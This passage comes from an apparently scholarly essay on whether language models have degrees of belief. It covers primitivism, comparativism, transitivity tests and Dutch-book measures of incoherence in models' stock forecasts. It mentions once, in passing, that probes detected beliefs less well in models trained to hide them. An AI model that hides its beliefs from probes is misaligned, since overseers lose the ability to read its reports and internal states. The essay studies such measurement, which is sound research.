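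The blogger replied that we infer that plates exist as things with causal powers, which seems to make them more than as-if objects. Geologists can also measure the plates' movements directly, whereas Smolin and Wilder infer the hidden number entirely from a model's answers. The analogy is therefore most convincing against someone who thinks that nothing we infer from its effects can be real, and weaker against a mentalist, who accepts such inferences but wants to know what in the network causes the answers to agree.

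A skeptic might instead say that belief requires consciousness, which quasi-beliefs lack. *AI Wellbeing* argues against this requirement. If an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether their minds had the right structure for consciousness. But someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could reply that, until we knew whether the aliens were conscious, we would know only about their quasi-beliefs.

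## Treating credence as a primitive notion

Betting, preference-based, functional-role and interpretationist accounts all try to explain what it is to have a credence. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, Eriksson and Hájek argue that the leading definitions based on bets and preferences fail. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, one we use without defining it in simpler terms.

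We can understand a primitive concept through the theory it belongs to. Modern geometry doesn't define "point" or "line", but it relates them through axioms, such as the axiom that exactly one line passes through any two different points. Similarly, we can learn what a credence is by learning that evidence changes it, that it combines with desires to guide choices, and that a rational person's credences obey the probability axioms. Eriksson and Hájek take probabilism to be our best theory of rational belief and decision, and they regard degree of belief as its basis.

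This view differs from a functional-role account, which says that certain causes and effects make a state a credence. A primitivist treats the same connections as claims about credences, some of which could turn out to be false. For example, if people who are 80% confident of something regularly bet as if they were 70% confident, a primitivist could say that they bet too cautiously. The Zen monk is no problem for primitivism either, because nobody should expect credences to produce choices in a person who wants nothing.

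Existing definitions of credence have failed, but a successful one may still be possible. Some philosophers define credence as a tendency toward outright belief, without mentioning bets or preferences. But a theory can explain and predict a great deal with an undefined concept.

### Credence as a feeling

An older view identifies credence with the strength of a feeling of conviction. David Hume, for example, thought that a belief differs from a mere idea by being livelier. Ramsey objected that our strongest beliefs often come with practically no feeling, because we take them for granted. The physicist who stakes her life on her brakes probably feels nothing in particular when she presses the pedal, but she may feel strongly about fusion, even though she is less confident about it.

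Ramsey also objected that assigning numbers to feelings would be inconvenient, but this objection is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes early experiments suggesting that sums of just noticeable differences could represent how bright a light looks or how loud a sound seems. Psychologists might be able to measure conviction in a similar way. But even a perfect measurement would show that the physicist has stronger feelings about fusion than about her brakes.

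Primitivists can accept Ramsey's objection to defining credence as a feeling, since they don't define it that way. Ramsey proposed instead that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Primitivists disagree with this if he meant it as a definition. If credence were a felt intensity, a language model would need conscious experience to have one, but primitivism itself doesn't require this.

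### Inferring credences from what a model can do

Primitivists treat a model's bets only as evidence of its credences. On their view, a model could bet without having any credences, and it could have a credence of 0.7 without being willing to bet at all, so checking for one kind of behavior cannot settle whether a model has credences.

One can instead use inference to the best explanation, which means inferring the hypothesis that, if true, would explain the evidence better than its competitors. A wet lawn suggests that it rained overnight, but if the road beside it is dry, a sprinkler is a better explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with popularizing this kind of inference in 1965.

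Keeling and Street consider an argument of this kind for credences in language models. The argument doesn't require a definition of credence, though they don't call themselves primitivists. They compare it to the "no-miracles" argument in the philosophy of science. That argument infers that our best theories are approximately true about unobservable things, because their successful predictions would otherwise be a miracle.

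Keeling and Street give the example of a model that explores a simulated environment by giving text commands such as "move left" and "move right". It receives only text in reply, but it can then describe the layout in detail. This may be because it has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about the environment, or because it has picked up statistical patterns in language that allow it to predict the right words in spatial reasoning tasks. They conclude that credences are a possible explanation, but that it would be a stretch to call them the best one without further evidence.

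Even if the model has beliefs about the layout, they may not come in degrees. It could find its way with outright beliefs alone, such as that the kitchen is to the left of the hall. A better test would measure whether the model's behavior depends on how strong the evidence is. For example, the model might go back to check a room after an ambiguous reply but not after a clear one.

Probes provide some further evidence, because finding information about truth inside a model makes it more plausible that the model has attitudes toward propositions. But Keeling and Street point out that these attitudes might not be beliefs. If a model's desires happened to be stronger for true propositions than for false ones, a probe could predict truth from the desires. And belief-like states would be credences only if the model paired propositions with quantities that represent its confidence in them. A probe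 that outputs 0.8 does not establish this, because the number may reflect only how well the probe separates true statements from false ones.

### When text prediction is a competing explanation

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that the text-statistics explanation must meet two conditions to defeat the argument for credences. It must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

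The fact that a model predicts tokens often fails the first condition. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a token prediction and a problem in logic. A model could have learned to reason because reasoning helps it predict such text, and it could have acquired credences because they help too. Likewise, explaining a person's behavior by her neurons doesn't obviously compete with explaining it by her beliefs.

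Where the explanations do compete, text prediction is the simpler one because it doesn't add mental states. But Grzankowski and colleagues argue that simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" fits any output, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do in a new situation.

A more specific rival hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns, makes better predictions. On this view, models should fail when someone changes a familiar problem. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon calls the injured boy "my son". Models correctly answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, but gave the same answer to a version in which the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without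 noticing that it was Noah. Such mistakes are weak evidence that models can't reason, since they don't show this about people either.

Primitivism makes a model's failures especially hard to weigh as evidence, because it doesn't require any particular behavior. A defender could explain away every failure, so each explanation should be testable. Grzankowski and colleagues say models have trouble counting the "r"s in "strawberry" because they process text as tokens rather than single letters. If that is correct, a model should do better when there are spaces between the letters.

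### The imitation objection

When a person says she is 80% sure, that is usually good evidence that she is. Keeling and Street think a model's statement is weaker evidence because the model learned to imitate human language. A model could learn from its training text that people typically sound sure about capital cities and unsure about obscure dates. It could then write "99%" for a capital city and "60%" for an obscure date without having any confidence of its own.

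This doesn't show that the reports are false. An actor may agree with every line of her script, but once we know she is reading it, we can't learn much about her opinions from her words. Keeling and Street also allow that a model's reports could count as evidence under the right circumstances.

One such circumstance might be that the reports fit the model's other behavior. Imitation easily explains why a model writes "60%" about an obscure date, but it less obviously explains why the model would also accept the bets that a 60% probability favors and revise both after seeing new evidence. A skeptic could reply that the model is imitating a person's choices as well as her words. But to do this consistently in unfamiliar cases, the model would need to keep track of how confident that person would be. A state that tracked this confidence would be close to a credence, though it might belong to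 an imagined person and not to the model.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that training on human text plausibly fully explains models' reports of conscious experience. The imitation objection is stronger for these reports than for reported probabilities, because researchers can compare a reported probability with the model's decisions, but it is unclear what they should compare with a report of pain.

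Findings since Keeling and Street wrote in 2024 have strengthened the case for using credences to explain some models' behavior. Smolin and Wilder predicted capable models' answers to many kinds of prompt from one inferred number, and Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model declined to answer by altering its internal activity. Other results weaken the case. Pal and colleagues' models often bet against their measured probabilities, Cooney's probes did worse on models trained to hide their beliefs, and Sun and colleagues were largely able to train a small model's reports and decisions separately. Since Pal and colleagues used older models and Sun and colleagues used a small one, the case is strongest for the most capable recent models.

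Smolin and Wilder's method also suits a primitivist because it treats every answer as a noisy measurement of a model's belief. They contrast this with earlier work that often treated the answer to a single prompt as the belief itself.

### Measuring temperature without defining it

A critic might say that primitivism leaves the main question unanswered, which is how anyone could establish that a model has a credence of 0.7 if nothing defines credence and no behavior is decisive.

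Scientists faced a similar problem with temperature, which they measured before they had a theory relating it to the motion of molecules. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* describes how Galileo measured temperature in 1592 with a tube in which contracting air drew up water. Fahrenheit invented the mercury thermometer about a century later.

Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2007) examines how scientists judged the accuracy of thermometers without relying on the thermometers themselves. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain why this was hard. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid, a scientist needs a law connecting the two, but testing the law seems to require already knowing the temperature. Different liquids also gave different readings, even when the thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water. When a mercury thermometer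 read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find the correct liquid for thermometers. He reasoned that equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should produce a mixture at 50. Readings from mercury thermometers came closest to the values he calculated, but he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected that assumption and thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc believed.

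In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 360.5 and 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees at temperatures up to about 340. The test assumed that an object can have only one temperature at a time, but it didn't require anyone to know what temperature was.

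This history supports the primitivist's distinction between what a quantity is and how to measure it. If each type of thermometer had defined its own kind of temperature, the water thermometer could not have been wrong.

Researchers can apply a version of Regnault's test to language models by treating two wordings of a question as two thermometers of the same type and checking whether they agree. The Yes-No approximation has trouble with this test, as Li and colleagues' reworded statements showed. Disagreement between separate conversations is harder to interpret, because each conversation might have its own credence, just as two rooms can have different temperatures.

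Regnault's test isn't always enough to choose between two types of thermometer, because each could be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the other. A model's stated probabilities and its sampled frequencies could also each be consistent but disagree, and consistency alone would then give no reason to prefer either as a measure of credence.

### A new kind of system

Measuring temperature began with undisputed cases, such as boiling water being hotter than ice. Finding a reliable fixed point still took work. NYU's notes describe how De Luc removed the dissolved air from some water and got it to boil steadily in an oil bath at 140 °C. But he never had to ask whether water could have a temperature at all.

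There are similarly clear cases of credence in people. The physicist is more confident in her brakes than in fusion, and a measure that implied the opposite would be wrong. No language model provides a case like this. A model that always affirms that 2 + 2 = 4 is a clear example of high credence only to someone who already thinks that models have credences. Agreement between different measurements might show that they all measure the same thing in the model, but that thing might not be a credence.

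Scientists extended temperature to conditions in which familiar thermometers failed. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, which, according to notes on Chang's book from NYU, were no better established than his and were supported mainly by their agreement with one another. That precedent might encourage researchers who compare several measures of a model's credence. But a furnace can heat water, which physically connects the new cases to the old ones, whereas researchers can't put a model in contact with a person to see whether their credences match.

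Grzankowski and colleagues call a related difficulty the "specificity problem". People typically feel bad when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If this discomfort is essential to belief, a model without it has no beliefs, but if it is only common among human believers, its absence doesn't matter. Keeling and Street use the invented word "schmedences" for states that resemble credences in some respects but are of a different kind. Under primitivism, a model might have credences or schmedences, but without a definition or agreed cases, the theory offers little help in telling them apart.

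Everyday language might supply some provisional cases. Grzankowski and colleagues treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as evidence about what "belief" means, though later findings could overturn it. They compare this to how the everyday concept of a plant gave biologists a rough idea of what to classify, even though biologists eventually excluded kelp. But many people doubt that any language model has beliefs, whereas hardly anyone doubted that oaks were plants. Ready attribution can also be a poor guide, since some users attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot.

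Grzankowski and colleagues also suggest attributing to models a simpler state, which they call "F-belief" after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An F-belief is an internal state that represents a proposition and has the standard causal role of a belief, but need not involve the emotions or self-awareness that may accompany human belief. A researcher could define a simple kind of credence in the same way and test whether a model has it. The answer would be clearer than any primitivism alone provides, but only because the researcher had replaced the undefined notion of credence with a functional definition.

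## Asking only which claim the model is more confident in

Comparativism explains credence, which primitivism leaves undefined, through comparisons of confidence between propositions. *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief* (Elliott, 2020) describes Sally, who is more confident that she will find good coffee in Melbourne than in Sydney. According to comparativists, her credences consist entirely of comparisons like this one. Someone may assign 0.8 to the Melbourne proposition and 0.6 to the Sydney one, but the numbers only represent her ranking of propositions.

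If comparativists are right, a language model could have degrees of confidence without having a number for any proposition, as long as it had a stable ranking. Konek adds in *Comparative Probabilities* that comparisons describe people more realistically than exact credences do, because people often have no opinion about which of two propositions is more plausible.

### The axioms of comparative probability

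De Finetti proposed five axioms for a rational ranking:

- Nontriviality: the agent is more confident in a proposition that must be true than in one that can't be true.
- Nonnegativity: she is at least as confident in any proposition as in one that can't be true.
- Transitivity: if she is at least as confident in A as in B, and in B as in C, she is at least as confident in A as in C.
- Totality: of any two propositions, she is at least as confident in one as in the other.
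- Quasi-additivity: adding the same alternative to two propositions, when it is incompatible with both, doesn't change their order.

Suppose a software bug is in exactly one of three modules, which are the parser, the database and the network. Quasi-additivity requires that someone who is more confident that the bug is in the parser than in the database also be more confident in "parser or network" than in "database or network".

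A probability function p matches a ranking if p(A) ≥ p(B) exactly when the agent is at least as confident in A as in B. Every ranking that matches a probability function satisfies the axioms. De Finetti conjectured that the reverse also holds, but in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five possibilities. Suppose one of five horses, a to e, will win a race, and a bettor has these opinions:

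| She is more confident that the winner is | than that the winner is |
|---|---|
| d | a or c |
| b or c | a or d |
| a or e | c or d |
| a, c or d | b or e |

If a probability function matched her ranking, the top three rows would give

p(d) > p(a) + p(c),
p(b) + p(c) > p(a) + p(d),
p(a) + p(e) > p(c) + p(d).

Adding these inequalities and canceling the terms that appear on both sides leaves p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), which contradicts the bottom row. Yet a ranking with all four opinions can satisfy de Finetti's axioms, because the axioms don't connect the bottom row with the others.

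In 1964 Dana Scott published a stronger condition that rules out such cases. It applies to two lists of propositions, matched in pairs, that contain the same number of truths whatever happens. If the agent is at least as confident in every proposition on one list as in its partner on the other, she must be equally confident in the two members of each pair. The columns of the table are two such lists, because each contains two truths if a, c or d wins and one if b or e wins. So the bettor can't rationally favor the left column in every row. Scott proved that, with finitely many possibilities, a ranking matches a probability function if and only if it satisfies this condition together with nontriviality, nonnegativity and totality.

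The bettor's ranking contains no cycle. A researcher who checked a model's comparisons only for cycles would therefore miss this kind of incoherence.

### Ranges instead of exact numbers

Even a ranking that satisfies Scott's condition usually matches many probability functions. Suppose a model is more confident that the bug is in the parser than in the database, and more confident in the database than in the network. It is also more confident in "database or network" than in the parser. These comparisons put the parser's probability between 1/3 and 1/2, the database's between 1/4 and 1/2, and the network's between 0 and 1/3. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03 fit the ranking, and so do 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

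When an agent is equally confident in two claims, that can narrow a range of possible probabilities to a single value. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a later paper by Elliott, gives an example with four possibilities. The agent is equally confident in each of the last three, and as confident in the first as in the other three combined. The first must then have a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

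Exact ties may be hard to find in a model. A researcher could instead narrow the ranges with lottery tickets, as in Savage's method but without a prize. For example, the researcher could ask whether the model is more confident that the bug is in the parser than that one of 40 tickets in a 100-ticket lottery will win.

### Collecting a model's comparisons

A researcher could test whether a model has a suitable ranking as follows:

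1. Choose a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is the case, and form every proposition that combines them. Three possibilities give 8 propositions and 28 pairs, and five give 32 propositions and 496 pairs.
2. Show the model each pair many times and ask which proposition it is more confident is true. Let it answer that it is equally confident in both or can't compare them.
3. Repeat every question with the propositions in the opposite order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, reports a pair as order-sensitive if the winner changes with the order or if either order produces a tie. Averaging the two results would hide the problem.
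4. Decide how often the model must choose a proposition for the comparison to count. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses thresholds of 50% and 90%.
5. Look for cycles.
6. Write each comparison as an inequality, such as p(parser) > p(database), and use linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to search for probabilities that satisfy them all. If some exist, find the lowest and highest probability that each proposition can have.

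A pair of claims that the model can't order contributes no inequality. The search still works, because Konek proves a version of Scott's theorem that doesn't require every pair to be ordered.

A comparativist might still learn something about the model's confidence from a ranking that matches no probability function. In *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, Elliott (2020) develops a version of comparativism with weaker coherence requirements.

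### How temperature affects the order

Comparisons of confidence may suit language models because a ranking can stay the same when the probabilities change. If a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" to each question, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds of "Yes" with their square root. A probability of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 3, so the probability falls to 0.75. A probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become about 1.22, so it falls to 0.55. The proposition with the higher probability ranks higher at every temperature, because changing the temperature raises all the odds to the same positive power, which preserves their order.

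Changing the temperature can make coherent numbers incoherent without affecting the ranking. Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" for three modules are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 they are about 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33, which sum to 1.23. Someone who read these numbers as credences would conclude that the model had become incoherent, while a comparativist would see the same order among the modules. If the "Yes" probabilities for the combined propositions were also coherent at a temperature of 1, the ranking of all the propositions would still match the original probabilities.

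The order may not survive when there are several ways to say yes:

| Proposition | Answers at temperature 1 | Total assent at 1 | Total assent at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes" 0.50, "No" 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | "Yes" 0.27, "Sure" 0.27, "No" 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

At a temperature of 0.5, each answer's probability becomes proportional to its square. For B, the squares are about 0.073 for each of the two assents and about 0.212 for "No", so total assent falls to 0.146/0.357, or 0.41. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely single token, which for B is "No". The model therefore appears more confident in A at this temperature, although it appeared more confident in B at the other.

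Asking for the comparison directly avoids this problem if the model can answer only "1" or "2", because the answer with the higher probability at one temperature has the higher probability at all of them. But temperature can still change the result if the threshold in step 4 is above 50%. A model that chooses A 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 chooses it 75% of the time at a temperature of 2, so the comparison passes a 90% threshold only at the lower temperature. If the model reasons before it answers, the more probable answer may also change with temperature, since temperature affects which reasoning it writes.

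### Experiments with relative confidence

In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) tested whether models give better information about their confidence when they compare questions. They were responding to a finding that GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions in 12 datasets, which leaves no way to rank those questions by confidence.

They used 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice tasks. After a model had answered the questions, they showed it pairs of questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They paired each question with up to 15 others chosen at random, then used methods for ranking tournament players to turn the model's choices into a score for each question. In one of these methods, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that question i is chosen over question j is sᵢ/(sᵢ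 + sⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two questions' scores.

Good scores should let a user discard wrong answers first. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore measured a model's accuracy on the answers with the highest scores, averaged over every possible cutoff. The table gives the gains from using comparisons, in percentage points:

| Model | Gain over one stated confidence | Gain over 15 sampled answers with stated confidences |
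|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The right-hand column is the fairer test, because a single stated confidence takes much less computation than 15 comparisons. The gains there are modest, and they come from whichever ranking method worked best for each model. Comparisons also helped more in some subjects than others. For Llama, they did better on average in science and mathematics, while repeated sampling did better on common-sense questions.

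*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) similarly found that paired multiple-choice questions gave better results overall than separate true-false questions or stated confidence.

These results support comparisons as a way to measure confidence, but they hardly test comparativism. The questions in Shrivastava and colleagues' study were mostly unrelated, and none combined the propositions in other questions. Any ranking of logically independent propositions matches some probability function as long as it has no cycles, so the experiment couldn't detect violations of quasi-additivity or Scott's condition. Shrivastava and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, even if the model was fairly confident of every answer, so the scores aren't credences.

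Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, more directly compared the two ways of expressing confidence. They gave GPT-4.1 mini two questions and asked it to pick the one it was more confident about, then answer both. They also sampled its answers to each question many times to measure their consistency. The model picked the question with the more consistent answers in only 55–68% of pairs, depending on the subject.

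Steyvers and colleagues then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence accurately in numbers and another to compare its confidence in different claims accurately. Each copy improved at its own task but not reliably at the other, and Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the models learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing one level of confidence. If a single ranking produced both the numbers and the comparisons, we might expect improvement in one to carry over to the other. A comparativist could reply that training changed only how the models expressed their ranking. Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks together improved its performance on both, which may have given it a more unified measure of confidence. But Llama made worse comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone.

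### Cycles and the order of presentation

A comparativist needs the choices to form a ranking. Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional cycles in the models' judgments. These cycles could be random errors in reporting a single ranking, or the models might not have one.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They asked seven open-weight models to compare items of four kinds, 50 of each. Two tasks had factual answers (which US city has the larger population and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two were about jokes and moral dilemmas. The researchers tested every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

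Chawla and colleagues tested whether models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that has a fixed score for each item and adds independent random noise to the scores will satisfy this condition. The seven models violated it more often than such noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

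A model can violate the condition without its choices forming a cycle. If the model chose A over C 60% of the time in this example, it would violate the condition, but its majority choices would still rank A above B and B above C. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) examines pairwise judgments of texts by JEV, a system it compares with language models. JEV's majority choices were transitive in 98.4% of the triples tested, but only 80.2% of the triples met the strong condition.

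Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one noisy ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed to have several rankings of cities. Denver came 41st out of 50 in the most common one, but third in two others, which together accounted for about two fifths of the model's choices. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to predict its choices about cities, isotopes and moral dilemmas. A single ranking isn't necessarily accurate. Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models had only one ranking of isotopes because they had learned too little about them.

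These experiments asked about population and half-life, not confidence, but mixed rankings would cause the same problem for confidence. Suppose a model ranks three propositions differently in three conversations:

| Conversation | Most confident | Middle | Least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The model ranks A above B in two of three conversations, B above C in two, and C above A in two. Each conversation has a consistent ranking, but the majority choices form a cycle. So a researcher who asks about each pair in a separate conversation may find a cycle that no single conversation contains. Asking about all the pairs in one conversation would avoid this, but earlier answers could then influence later ones.

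Presentation order seems to matter most in close comparisons. JEV reversed its judgment in 11.5% of pairs when it had given its choice a probability between 0.50 and 0.70, but in none of 12,103 pairs when that probability was above 0.95. If language models behave similarly, leaving order-sensitive pairs unresolved would mainly remove near ties, which would widen the ranges without changing the clear comparisons. In Steyvers and colleagues' test of relative confidence, the untrained model chose whichever question came first 55% of the time. This overall bias is small, but the figure doesn't measure how often the choice changed when the same two questions swapped places.

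### Being twice as confident

Someone about to roll a die can be five times as confident that she will roll at least a 2 as that she will roll a 1. A ranking of propositions by confidence seems to leave out such ratios, since it records only which proposition comes higher.

Comparativists often explain what "five times as confident" means by comparing confidence to length. One stick is five times as long as another if it is as long as five copies of the shorter stick laid end to end. Similarly, someone who is equally confident in each of a die's six incompatible outcomes is five times as confident of rolling at least 2 as of rolling a 1, because five of those outcomes are at least 2. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, argues that at least some comparativists can make sense of "twice as confident" using comparisons alone.

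Elliott objects that there aren't always enough copies. Suppose Sally and Bob have each narrowed the world down to the same two possibilities. Sally is much more confident in the first than in the second, while Bob is only slightly more confident in the first. They rank the possibilities identically, so comparativists must say they have the same degrees of confidence.

A comparativist might dismiss this difference as an illusion, like the idea that 30 °C is twice as hot as 15 °C. Elliott replies that such differences help to explain choices. Suppose one agent has credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 that a bug is in the parser, the database and the network, and another has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both are as confident in "parser" as in "database or network", and both rank the database above the network. A repair would save an hour if the bug is in the database but waste two hours if it is in the network.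 The first agent should expect the repair to save 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 hours, while the second should expect it to waste 0.1 hours. They should therefore make different choices despite having the same ranking.

Adding lottery tickets to the ranking would separate these agents, since only one of them is more confident that the bug is in the database than that the winning ticket is among 35 out of 100. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott responds that a comparativist must give a reason to think agents have these richer rankings. He thinks preferences already explain many ratios. Suppose someone is indifferent between gaining four points if the bug is in the network and gaining one point if it is in the database. She is then four times as confident in the database as in the network. He compares this to density, whose ratios we understand through mass and volume.

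In practice, researchers can ask a model as many lottery questions as they like, so they may still be able to find a narrow range without the missing copies. But a reasoning model might estimate a 42% chance that the bug is in the parser and conclude that this is more likely than a win for 40 tickets. Its comparison would then depend on a number, which is the reverse of what comparativism claims.

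Lottery questions also can't reveal some differences in confidence. Elliott imagines that Sally comes to doubt even logical truths and moves all her credences toward the middle, so that a credence of p becomes 0.98p + 0.01. Her ranking of propositions, including lottery propositions, stays the same. But she now prefers a certain $90 to a gamble that pays $100 if a logical truth holds and costs her $1,000 otherwise, because she values the gamble at 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $89. Similarly, a model that had learned never to be certain of anything could have the same ranking as one that was certain of logical truths and still make different decisions.

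A comparativist can accept that numerical credences are partly conventional. Konek proposes that an agent's credences are the estimates of truth that best make sense of her comparisons, whether or not anyone has made those estimates. For example, a grandmother who predicts the weather by watching cows may think rain is more likely than not. A 60% forecast would make sense of her opinion even if she had never thought of a number. On this view, a researcher could attribute a credence of 0.6 to a model without finding that number in its network, but other numbers might make equally good sense of the model's comparisons.

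### Claims that can't be compared

Konek describes someone who has no opinion about whether copper is more likely to exceed one price than nickel is to exceed another. She is neither more confident in one proposition nor equally confident in both, so her ranking violates totality, and no single probability function matches it.

Konek discusses using a set of probability functions in such cases. The agent is at least as confident in A as in B only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. If some functions give copper a higher probability and others give nickel a higher one, she is neither more confident in one than the other nor equally confident in both. By contrast, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in a 2023 paper listed on PhilArchive, defend a general principle about comparative expressions which, applied to confidence, implies that the agent must be at least as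 confident in one of the propositions as in the other.

A forced choice can't show whether a model is equally confident in two propositions or makes no comparison between them, because the model will name one either way. In both cases, it could choose each half of the time. A researcher could try making one proposition slightly more likely, for example by lowering the price that copper has to exceed. If the model had been equally confident in both, it should now favor the copper proposition. If it still chooses each half of the time, it may be making no comparison, though it may also have failed to detect such a small change.

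## Measuring incoherence and judging what it rules out

Tests of language models keep finding numbers that break the probability axioms. Whether these numbers can still be credences may depend on how badly they break the axioms, though one response is that any violation rules them out. A model whose probabilities for rain and no rain sum to 1.002 seems a better candidate for having credences than one whose probabilities sum to 1.6.

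### De Finetti's theorem and a measure of incoherence

De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. It is easy to see why coherent probabilities prevent a Dutch book. Every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero, and so does every combination of such bets. A combination that made money whatever happened would have a positive expected profit, so there can't be one. It is harder to prove that incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book.

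Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this theorem into a measure. They treat a model's stated probabilities as ticket prices and calculate how much an opponent could be certain of winning. If the opponent buys bᵢ tickets on event i at price pᵢ, the profit in outcome j is

Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), summed over all events i,

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, and a negative bᵢ means selling. The opponent may buy and sell at most one ticket in total, counting fractions, and chooses the bets that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. The profit in that outcome is the measure of incoherence.

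In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range and 0.3833 that it would fall in the range just above. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either range. The opponent buys a third of a ticket on each single range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, the opponent collects a third on one ticket and pays out a third on another. If it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays. The opponent keeps about 0.011 in every case.

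This profit also equals the distance from the probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest change to any one probability. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent.

The measure doesn't require knowing what happened, and a low value doesn't imply accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. The measure also depends on which events the questions cover, because adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

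### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to 15 models and 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. They gave each model the stock's returns for the previous 60 days and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate conversation.

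The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities had to change by at most 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, while at least one of Mistral's had to change by about 20 points. More capable models in the study, such as Claude Fable 5, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, so coherence doesn't simply increase with general ability.

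Accuracy varied much less. The average squared error of the forecasts ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because next-day returns are so hard to predict that good forecasters have little advantage. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Questions that linked events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Adding questions about pairs of stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the average profit a bettor could guarantee against the model by 0.0024, more than doubling that profit. Part of this increase could come from asking more questions, but among sets of eight events, closely linked sets also produced more incoherence than loosely linked ones.

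Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that a phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism and a guess of 70% that the person admitted was uninformed. Even a tenfold increase leaves the average near 0.02, far below Mistral's figure without any note.

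Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only modestly.

### Older models and a human pattern

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors followed a pattern familiar from people. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as a day in England being rainy and its being cold. They then combined the answers into expressions that coherent probabilities would make zero, such as

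P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

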